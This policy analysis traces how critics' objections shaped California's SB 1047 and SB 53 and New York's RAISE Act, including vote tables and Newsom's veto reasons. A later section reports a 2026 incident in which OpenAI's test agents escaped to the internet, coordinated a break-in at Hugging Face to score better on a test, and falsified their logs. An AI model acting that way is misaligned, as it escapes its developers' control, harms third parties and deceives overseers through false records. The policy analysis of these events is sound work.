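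Transformer's October account of the lobbying lists NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network as opponents, and labour groups, start-ups, investors and AI researchers as supporters. It mentions no free-speech or civil-liberties organisation. The Tech Oversight Project's campaign statement highlights parents and advocacy groups but doesn't name a speech organisation either. Neither account is a complete list, and New York publishes no register like California's, so the New York Civil Liberties Union or EFF could have sent a letter that went unreported. FIRE's January 2026 article on AI laws did not name the act.

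After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Travis Hall, CDT's director for state engagement, applauded New York and California in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. He called transparency a baseline for accountability and the two laws a starting point for further legislation. CDT had signed the 2024 letter defending code as speech against the ENFORCE Act, but Hall raised no free-speech objection in his statement to making developers publish their safety plans.

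## Did any response change critics' positions or the bills' fate?

Most of SB 1047's prominent critics objected both to its wording and to the idea of a state regulating AI models at all. Amendments could resolve only the first objection, and several of these critics praised the changes but continued to oppose the bill.

### Critics before and after the amendments

Wiener made his last major changes to SB 1047 in mid-August 2024. These are the positions of the main critics before and after that, and on SB 53 a year later:

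| Critic | SB 1047 before mid-August 2024 | SB 1047 afterwards | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Support if amended | Not among the supporters that sponsors named | No registered position |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Not among the supporters that sponsors named | Support |
| Mozilla | Wanted significant changes | Asked Newsom to pursue alternatives | No registered position |
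| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| Meta | Oppose | Oppose | No registered position of its own |
| Anthropic | Would not support without amendments | Cautious support | Support |
| Representative Zoe Lofgren | Wanted the bill set aside | Wanted the bill rejected | No registered position |

Anthropic is the clearest case of a critic won over by amendments. In July 2024 the company told Wiener it could not support the bill unless he cut back its "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules", according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. He made many of the changes it wanted, and on 21 August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But Anthropic keeps the weights of its main models private, and its requests mostly concerned enforcement and how much the state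 should prescribe in advance. Its change of position is good evidence that concessions can win over a company that accepts regulation in principle, but weak evidence of how open-source developers would respond.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) changed its position much less. In April 2024, it argued that the federal government was the right body to deal with AI safety (CalChamber, 2024). In June it wrote that Wiener's amendments took "important steps in responding to the open-source community", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but it still objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses. In early August CalChamber still told readers that developers had to make a positive safety determination before training a model, although the committee had removed that duty about seven weeks earlier.

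Other opponents said outright that amendments would not be enough. In a coalition letter in late August, the R Street Institute and its co-signatories acknowledged changes made "in good faith" but argued that they "cannot alter the bill's fundamental problem". On 30 August, after the last amendment, two trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), asked Newsom to veto the bill. When OpenAI came out against the bill, Wiener complained that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to a copy of his press release on Longterm Wiki. OpenAI's opposition therefore gave him nothing to amend.

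Companies and organisations with a stake in open models did not change their positions either. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) listed Mozilla as an opponent, and Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) listed Meta as one. Meta did not register a position on SB 53 in its own name, although trade associations it belongs to opposed that bill.

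Wiener met only some of EFF's requests on SB 1047, and neither EFF nor Oakland Privacy was among the supporters the sponsors named on the day of the veto. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) listed Oakland Privacy, but not EFF, as a supporter in its final analysis of SB 53, even though the first version of that bill had been close to the one EFF asked for in 2024.

The Chamber of Commerce softened its position on SB 53. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber and two other associations credited Wiener with "meaningful improvements" and asked for specific amendments, such as more time to investigate an incident before reporting it. By September 2025 the Chamber was mostly arguing about how California should regulate frontier models, rather than whether it should, as it had in 2024.

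### The letters from Congress

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote or signed three letters about SB 1047 in twelve days. Wiener's August amendments came between the second and third, so her letters are the best available record of how one critic responded to the changes.

On 7 August she asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. In the letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she accepted that the danger of releasing capable models openly might justify the bill's precautions, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise". She cited a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which had just advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. The bill's supporters sent her a written rebuttal on 11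 August.

Four days later, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats urged Newsom to veto the bill. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this intervention in state politics "a rare move" for members of Congress. The Assembly Appropriations Committee did not approve the amendments until later that day, so the members were objecting to the July text.

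On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly about the amended bill, attaching a staff memo on the changes. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" and welcomed CalCompute, the whistleblower protections and particularly the new duty to publish safety documents. But they found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" and asked the legislature not to pass it.

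Most of their remaining objections had little to do with the bill's wording. They thought researchers had not yet developed the tests and standards the bill relied on, that the evidence of catastrophic risk was too thin for such a restrictive law, and that California should defer to Congress. They also expected the bill to push developers to keep their most capable models closed. They argued that California could not stop someone in another state from publishing a modified model, so the bill would harm open-source development without keeping dangerous weights away from anyone. Like Dean Ball's objection, their open-source objection concerned a responsibility that Wiener was unwilling to drop.

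The three parts that Lofgren and Eshoo liked became most of SB 53. There is no evidence that Wiener worked from their letter, but he could have learned from it in August 2024 which parts of his earlier bill drew the least opposition.

After the veto, Lofgren commended Newsom and repeated that the federal government should handle the subject (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took up that argument and asked the members of Congress who had sought the veto to pass the provisions they had praised (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). Congress had still not passed a comparable law when Newsom signed SB 53 a year later.

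### How legislators voted

Senate support for SB 1047 fell after Wiener amended it, which suggests that his concessions did not win over legislators. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, before the main concessions. When it voted again in August, after them, the margin was 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

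| Vote | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first passage | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly privacy committee, first hearing | 8–0 | 10–0 |
| Assembly floor | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Senate, final text | 30–9 | 29–8 |

FastDemocracy's figure for the Assembly vote on SB 1047 differs by one from the 49 to 15 that Senator Scott Wiener announced on the day of the vote. Assembly members can change or add votes after a roll call if the result stays the same, which may explain the difference. The count for SB 53 changed more. The Senate Rules Committee first recorded it as 45 to 7, and it later became 59 to 7.

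The amendments probably did not cost SB 1047 votes in the Senate. Few people outside the legislature had heard of the bill in May, and Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren and OpenAI all attacked it over the summer. Senators also often pass a bill in May expecting the Assembly to change it. But any goodwill the concessions earned did not make up for the new opposition.

The Senate first voted on SB 53 before Wiener added its publishing duties, so the votes on the final texts of SB 1047 and SB 53 are a better comparison. The Senate split almost identically on the two, although SB 53 imposed much lighter requirements. In the Assembly, SB 53 received 11 more votes in favour and nine fewer against. Neither bill came close to failing in either house, so both would still have passed if a few legislators had changed their minds about free speech.

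Newsom's veto decided SB 1047's fate. The legislature could have overridden it with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had enough support in the Senate but was about six votes short in the Assembly. An override was unlikely anyway, since the last one was more than forty years earlier.

### Newsom's stated reasons

In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". He wanted a law that could adapt as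 the technology changed and drew on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

In his SB 1047 veto message, Newsom did not mention the First Amendment, open-source software or a developer's responsibility for copies of its model. Nor did he cite the warning on Chamber of Progress's campaign page that the bill would "require costly defense in court", a practical reason to consider the constitutional argument even if he thought the state would win. He also rejected one of Lofgren's main arguments, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

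One of Wiener's concessions had made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's complaint about small models. In June, Wiener dropped the clause that covered cheaper models with similar performance, largely to reassure start-ups and open-source developers.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not fully explain his decisions, because several apply equally well to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 also relies on a compute threshold, and it reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. Newsom signed it even though the Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that his own working group advised against thresholds based on company size. SB 53's requirements also do not depend on whether a model handles sensitive data, and the law is arguably less adaptable than SB 1047 because no agency can adjust its thresholds. Of his stated reasons, only the severity of SB 1047's standards and the lack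 of an expert study clearly distinguish the two bills.

The bill's supporters suspected other motives. Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom had criticised the bill for going too far and for not going far enough. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry".

The best evidence that open-source objections influenced Newsom is a remark he made before the veto. At the Dreamforce technology conference in San Francisco on 17 September, he said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. He was talking about innovation and the state's economy, not the Constitution. He probably had open source in mind when he decided, but he might have vetoed the bill anyway, since the industry had other objections to it. There is no comparable evidence that the free-speech objection influenced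 him.

### Why SB 53 became law

Wiener narrowed SB 53 far more than he had narrowed SB 1047, and Newsom signed it. The removal of limits on release may be why he signed, but at least three other things had also changed by September 2025.

The sponsors relied heavily on the June report from Newsom's expert working group. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Rules Committee, the Secure AI Project and its allies acknowledged that the report did not endorse any bill, then matched SB 53's main provisions to its recommendations one by one. It would have been awkward for Newsom to veto a bill built on advice he had asked for, but he did not insist on all of that advice. Wiener had removed the outside audits, even though they fitted the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and kept the revenue threshold. The report may therefore have mattered more as political cover than as a guide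 to the bill's contents.

Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had been among SB 1047's best-known open-source critics. In August 2024, CalChamber reported, she warned in Fortune that the bill would "stifle our open-source community" and urged California to adopt rules that helped open development instead. Newsom gave her a leading part in designing the alternative. Wiener had also tried to recruit critics, through his board seat and advisory committee, but Newsom brought Li in before the new bill's main provisions existed and gave her real influence over them.

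Anthropic's support is a second possible explanation. The company wrote to the Assembly committee that SB 53 relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". A leading developer's endorsement made it harder to argue that the bill would drive the industry out of California. But Anthropic had also given SB 1047 cautious support, and Newsom vetoed that bill. Its endorsement of SB 53 also came late: the company is not on the Senate's list of supporters, checked on 9 September, but is in the Assembly's analysis of 11 September. Wiener had made his last major amendments by then, so Anthropic's support was probably partly a result of the lighter duties.

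The political climate had also changed. In 2024, Lofgren and others had argued that Congress was working on the subject. In the summer of 2025, Congress instead considered stopping states from regulating AI, a proposal the US Senate rejected 99 to 1. A Democratic governor could present a state law as filling a gap in federal law. Opinion about the danger had also shifted. Lofgren and Eshoo had found no sound evidentiary basis for SB 1047, but the working group described growing evidence for some risks, including AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

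Election spending by AI companies and investors grew during 2025, which further complicates the comparison. This spending would have given politicians a reason to reject SB 53, so it cannot explain why the bill succeeded, but it may help explain why its requirements were so light.

Because all of this changed between the veto and the signature, three bills are too few to tell how much each cause contributed, but they do rule out some simple explanations. SB 53 passed without the endorsement of EFF or any major open-source organisation, so a frontier AI bill can pass without one. The main trade associations opposed both California bills and SB 53 was still signed, so their opposition alone does not stop a bill. Anthropic's support alone is also not enough to get a bill signed.

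Objections to the ban on risky releases fit the outcomes best. Legislators passed the ban twice, in SB 1047 and in the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act. Neither governor let it become law, though both accepted bills that required companies to publish their safety plans. One would expect this pattern if the objections had been decisive, but also if the governors simply wanted lighter regulation for large companies, because the ban was the most demanding rule in both bills.

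### Evidence on each response

Concessions may have saved SB 1047 in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. On 7 August 2024 the committee placed the bill on its suspense file, a list of costly bills that it decides on together and can kill without explanation. Eight days later it passed the bill 11 to 3, with the amendments. Wiener told KQED that he had made these changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom while the state faced a huge budget deficit. One change removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have been a new state office. The concessions did not win over Newsom, and they annoyed some people who wanted a stronger law. *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, complained that industry pressure had forced Wiener to "effectively erase" the bill's enforcement mechanisms, though it expressed hope that a weakened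 law would be a foundation for later ones.

A new bill could much better test the effect of conceding on speech and open source. If a California legislator reintroduced the final text of SB 1047, adding only an exemption for released weights, and a governor signed it under otherwise similar conditions, the open-source objection would look decisive. A veto would suggest that the objection was secondary. It would also help to have accounts from Appropriations Committee members and staff of what they would have done with the July text.

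Rebutting has the weakest record. Andreessen Horowitz answered Wiener's letter with a longer one and did not change its position. Lofgren signed the request for a veto four days after the bill's supporters sent her corrections. Chamber of Progress noted Wiener's denial on its campaign page but still warned about prison for perjury. The best argument for rebutting is that the worst claims may have had little effect on the decision to veto the bill. Newsom did not repeat the warning about jail, and neither did Lofgren and Eshoo in their letter of 19 August, but they may never have believed it. The reports in which California state agencies advised the governor whether to sign SB 1047 would show which claims his advisers took seriously and whether anyone raised the First Amendment.

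Wiener can point to Oakland Privacy's support for SB 53 as a sign that recruiting allies worked, though the loss of the customer-records rules may explain that support better. Lawrence Lessig's endorsement did not prevent the veto, and no open-source foundation followed him. Newsom's appointment of Li is the strongest evidence that recruiting helped, because SB 53 grew out of her group's report and met much less resistance on open source. Newsom's staff could say whether her presence made the difference, and EFF could help by explaining why it took no position on SB 53.

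## What the concessions cost in safety

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally exploited a software flaw, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, one of the organisations that had asked Wiener to change SB 1047 two years earlier. An agent is a model that works towards a goal through many steps with little supervision. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to do better on a cybersecurity test. They also falsified parts of their activity logs. SB 53 had been in force since January, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

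### Why SB 53 did not cover the break-in

Developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and Wiener had narrowed three of them in September 2025. The table compares the definitions in the July and September 2025 analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

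| Kind of incident | July 2025 | Final law | The break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission | Always counts | Counts only if it causes death or injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | Much less harm |
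| A developer loses control of a model | Counts if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Counts only if it causes death or injury | No reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Counts unless a test was designed to elicit the deception | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The falsified logs came closest to meeting the final definition. The agents were taking a hacking test that was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI. OpenAI would probably have had to report the logs under the July wording. Under the final wording, the state could still have argued that hundreds of agents secretly coordinating an attack showed an increased risk of catastrophe, since the law lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the possible causes. OpenAI could have replied that a break-in on this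 scale was very far from killing 50 people.

Snow's office took the narrower view. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. The legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), give that view some support, because they describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts". But the law also requires reports to state whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so it does not exclude unreleased models altogether.

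On 21 August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A serious incident would be conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without affecting another company. Constantin describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI once fought, but the company is not on the Assembly committee's list of the bill's opponents. It had openly opposed SB 1047.

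### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

In September 2026, Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The text that passed in 2024 supports his view for the reporting and audit requirements, but much less for the ban on risky releases.

The bill's duties would have applied only if the agents ran on a covered model, and the attack does not prove that they did. Developers can make models more capable without using more compute, so a model that could break into another company might still have fallen below the compute threshold.

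Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident to the attorney general within 72 hours if the model was covered. A model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, could count as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt. But the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument as under SB 53.

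SB 1047 would also have required an outside audit in 2026. The auditor might not have finished before June or found the flaw, and the audit would probably have been most useful after the attack. OpenAI voluntarily let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the attack, but limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two organisations also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor checking compliance with SB 1047 could hardly have ignored those safeguards. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits earlier.

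The company would still have chosen and paid its auditor. At a state Senate hearing in October 2026, METR's Rif Saurous said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

The shutdown rule would have added little. It required a developer to be able to stop its model, which OpenAI could presumably do on its own computers, and generally let the company decide when to do so. The ban on risky releases probably would not have applied, because it exempted models that a developer was using only for training or reasonable evaluation. The state could have argued that a test with a route to the internet was not reasonable, but a rule written mainly for releases would have been hard to enforce that way.

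The attorney general might have sought a penalty against OpenAI for failing to take reasonable care. The state would have had to prove a violation that harmed property, involved theft or threatened public safety, and the attack on Hugging Face might have qualified. For a covered model, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum. But the duty of care concerned critical harms, so the state would also have had to connect OpenAI's carelessness to a risk of catastrophe.

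### Which critics won the changes that mattered

The changes that did most to keep the break-in outside SB 53 were not caused by speech and open-source critics. Assembly staff listed the narrower incident definitions among the amendments made "to address opposition concerns", and the opposition letters they quoted dealt mainly with cost, secrecy, scope and unclear duties. The trade groups also asked Wiener not to hold developers responsible for models that others had modified, and open-source developers may have benefited from the new requirement that tampering with weights cause injury to count as an incident. But that requirement made no difference in this case, because OpenAI was testing its own models.

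Wiener's decision to make developers' risk assessments of internal use confidential could have mattered more. Without it, outsiders might have learned before the attack how OpenAI judged the danger of its agents escaping. Removing SB 53's audits made no difference in 2026, since they would not have started until 2030.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protection. Nothing suggests, though, that an outside tester wanted to warn the state about OpenAI and was afraid to.

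The biggest loss was SB 1047 itself, with its 72-hour reporting deadline and early audits. Newsom vetoed it after 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. He had voiced concern about open source shortly before the veto, so that objection may have contributed, but he gave other reasons for his decision.

Most of Wiener's concessions to open-source developers would not have reduced safety in this case. His limits on shutdown requirements and on responsibility for fine-tuned models applied to copies outside the original developer's control, but OpenAI controlled the models behind these agents. The changes to SB 53 that answered speech concerns did not reduce safety here either. For example, the narrower definition of a cyberattack still covers attacks that a model carries out by itself.

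The possible exception is the performance clause that Wiener removed from SB 1047 in June 2024. Without that clause, the bill might not have covered OpenAI's model if the model was below the compute threshold but performed as well as models above it.

Dropping the ban on risky releases would reduce safety if a company published the weights of a model that could carry out an attack like the break-in, because neither California nor New York could stop the release and nobody could recall the copies. The break-in itself cannot show how much safety was lost by dropping the ban. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), SB 1047 would have scored higher than SB 53 on safety because of its deployment ban. The analysis compares the laws with a set of principles, so it does not show how many dangerous releases the ban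 would have prevented.

Wiener now questions how much control is still possible. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can already download countless open models, many of them developed abroad. A ban on new releases could not affect those models, but it could still have applied to more dangerous ones released later.

### The case for passing the modest law

Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, so without SB 53's lighter terms, California might have had no frontier AI law when the agents attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 at least gave large developers binding duties to publish and report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credited the law with holding developers to their commitments but argued that "mere transparency is insufficient".

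How well those duties work is still uncertain. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The law has served as a template. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to follow it, and Illinois enacted a frontier AI law too. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This suggests that states adopt a modest law more readily than a strict one, although they may also copy its gaps.

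Once enacted, SB 53 could also be amended. When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the law's built-in update process would not have fixed this problem, because from 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

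Some people involved in the 2024 dispute think the delay was harmful. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy "by about two years". Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. The two-year estimate is rough but seems reasonable, since by November 2026 Newsom was recommending several measures similar to those he had vetoed.

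### Newsom's return to shutdowns and audits

According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to recommend independent checks on safety frameworks, a way to require a "kill switch", and wider reporting of "loss-of-control incidents". He had also recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* lists AI safety groups among that bill's supporters and technology trade associations among its opponents. Neither law widened incident reporting, so the agencies still had to address it.

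Recommendations published on 18 November would require independent testing, cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors. These changes would restore much of what Wiener had given up over cost and secrecy. The recommendations would also go further than SB 1047 by letting state officials order an emergency shutdown themselves and limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

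The plan could also reopen the open-source dispute. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for baseline standards for "all AI companies" and for protocols that let companies shut down "their models". Legislators would have to decide whether small developers must meet those standards, and whether a company's models include copies that other people have downloaded. The second question caused problems for Wiener's April 2024 text. Reusing his later wording, which limited shutdown to models a developer controls, would resolve it.

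California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported that Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November, so someone else will have to sponsor the legislation.

### The federal draft and Cato's response

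In June 2026, before the break-in became public, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports, manage catastrophic risks and undergo regular audits by federally licensed organisations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the draft had "significant open-source protections" and welcomed them because open models allow a wider range of viewpoints.

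The draft therefore brought back outside audits while keeping protection for open source. The effect on safety depends on what the exemption covers. Protecting a developer from responsibility for other people's copies of its models would reduce safety little in a case like the break-in, but excusing an open developer from testing its own models before release could reduce it much more.

The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. California could then find it hard to strengthen SB 53, which would weaken the argument for passing a modest law and improving it later. Cato thought three years was too short and wanted broader federal control to prevent a patchwork of state rules that would restrict innovation and speech.

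Cato did not think the draft created major new problems for speech, but it worried that disclosure rules, costly compliance and strict auditors could together lead developers to make their models refuse lawful requests. It suggested a requirement that standards be neutral about content, except for a short list of catastrophic harms. Legislators could adopt that limit and still require incident reports and audits, since neither needs to control what opinions a model expresses.

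Cato's stronger objection was to the government's power to block a whole model. The Trump administration had just imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had responded by blocking access for everyone. Cato argued that "AI tools are speech" and asked Congress to restrict such powers. Newsom's shutdown proposal, made five months later, raises the same concern because officials could stop a model's lawful uses along with its dangerous ones. A narrow power to stop agents during an attack would be easier to defend than a power to withdraw a model from the public indefinitely.
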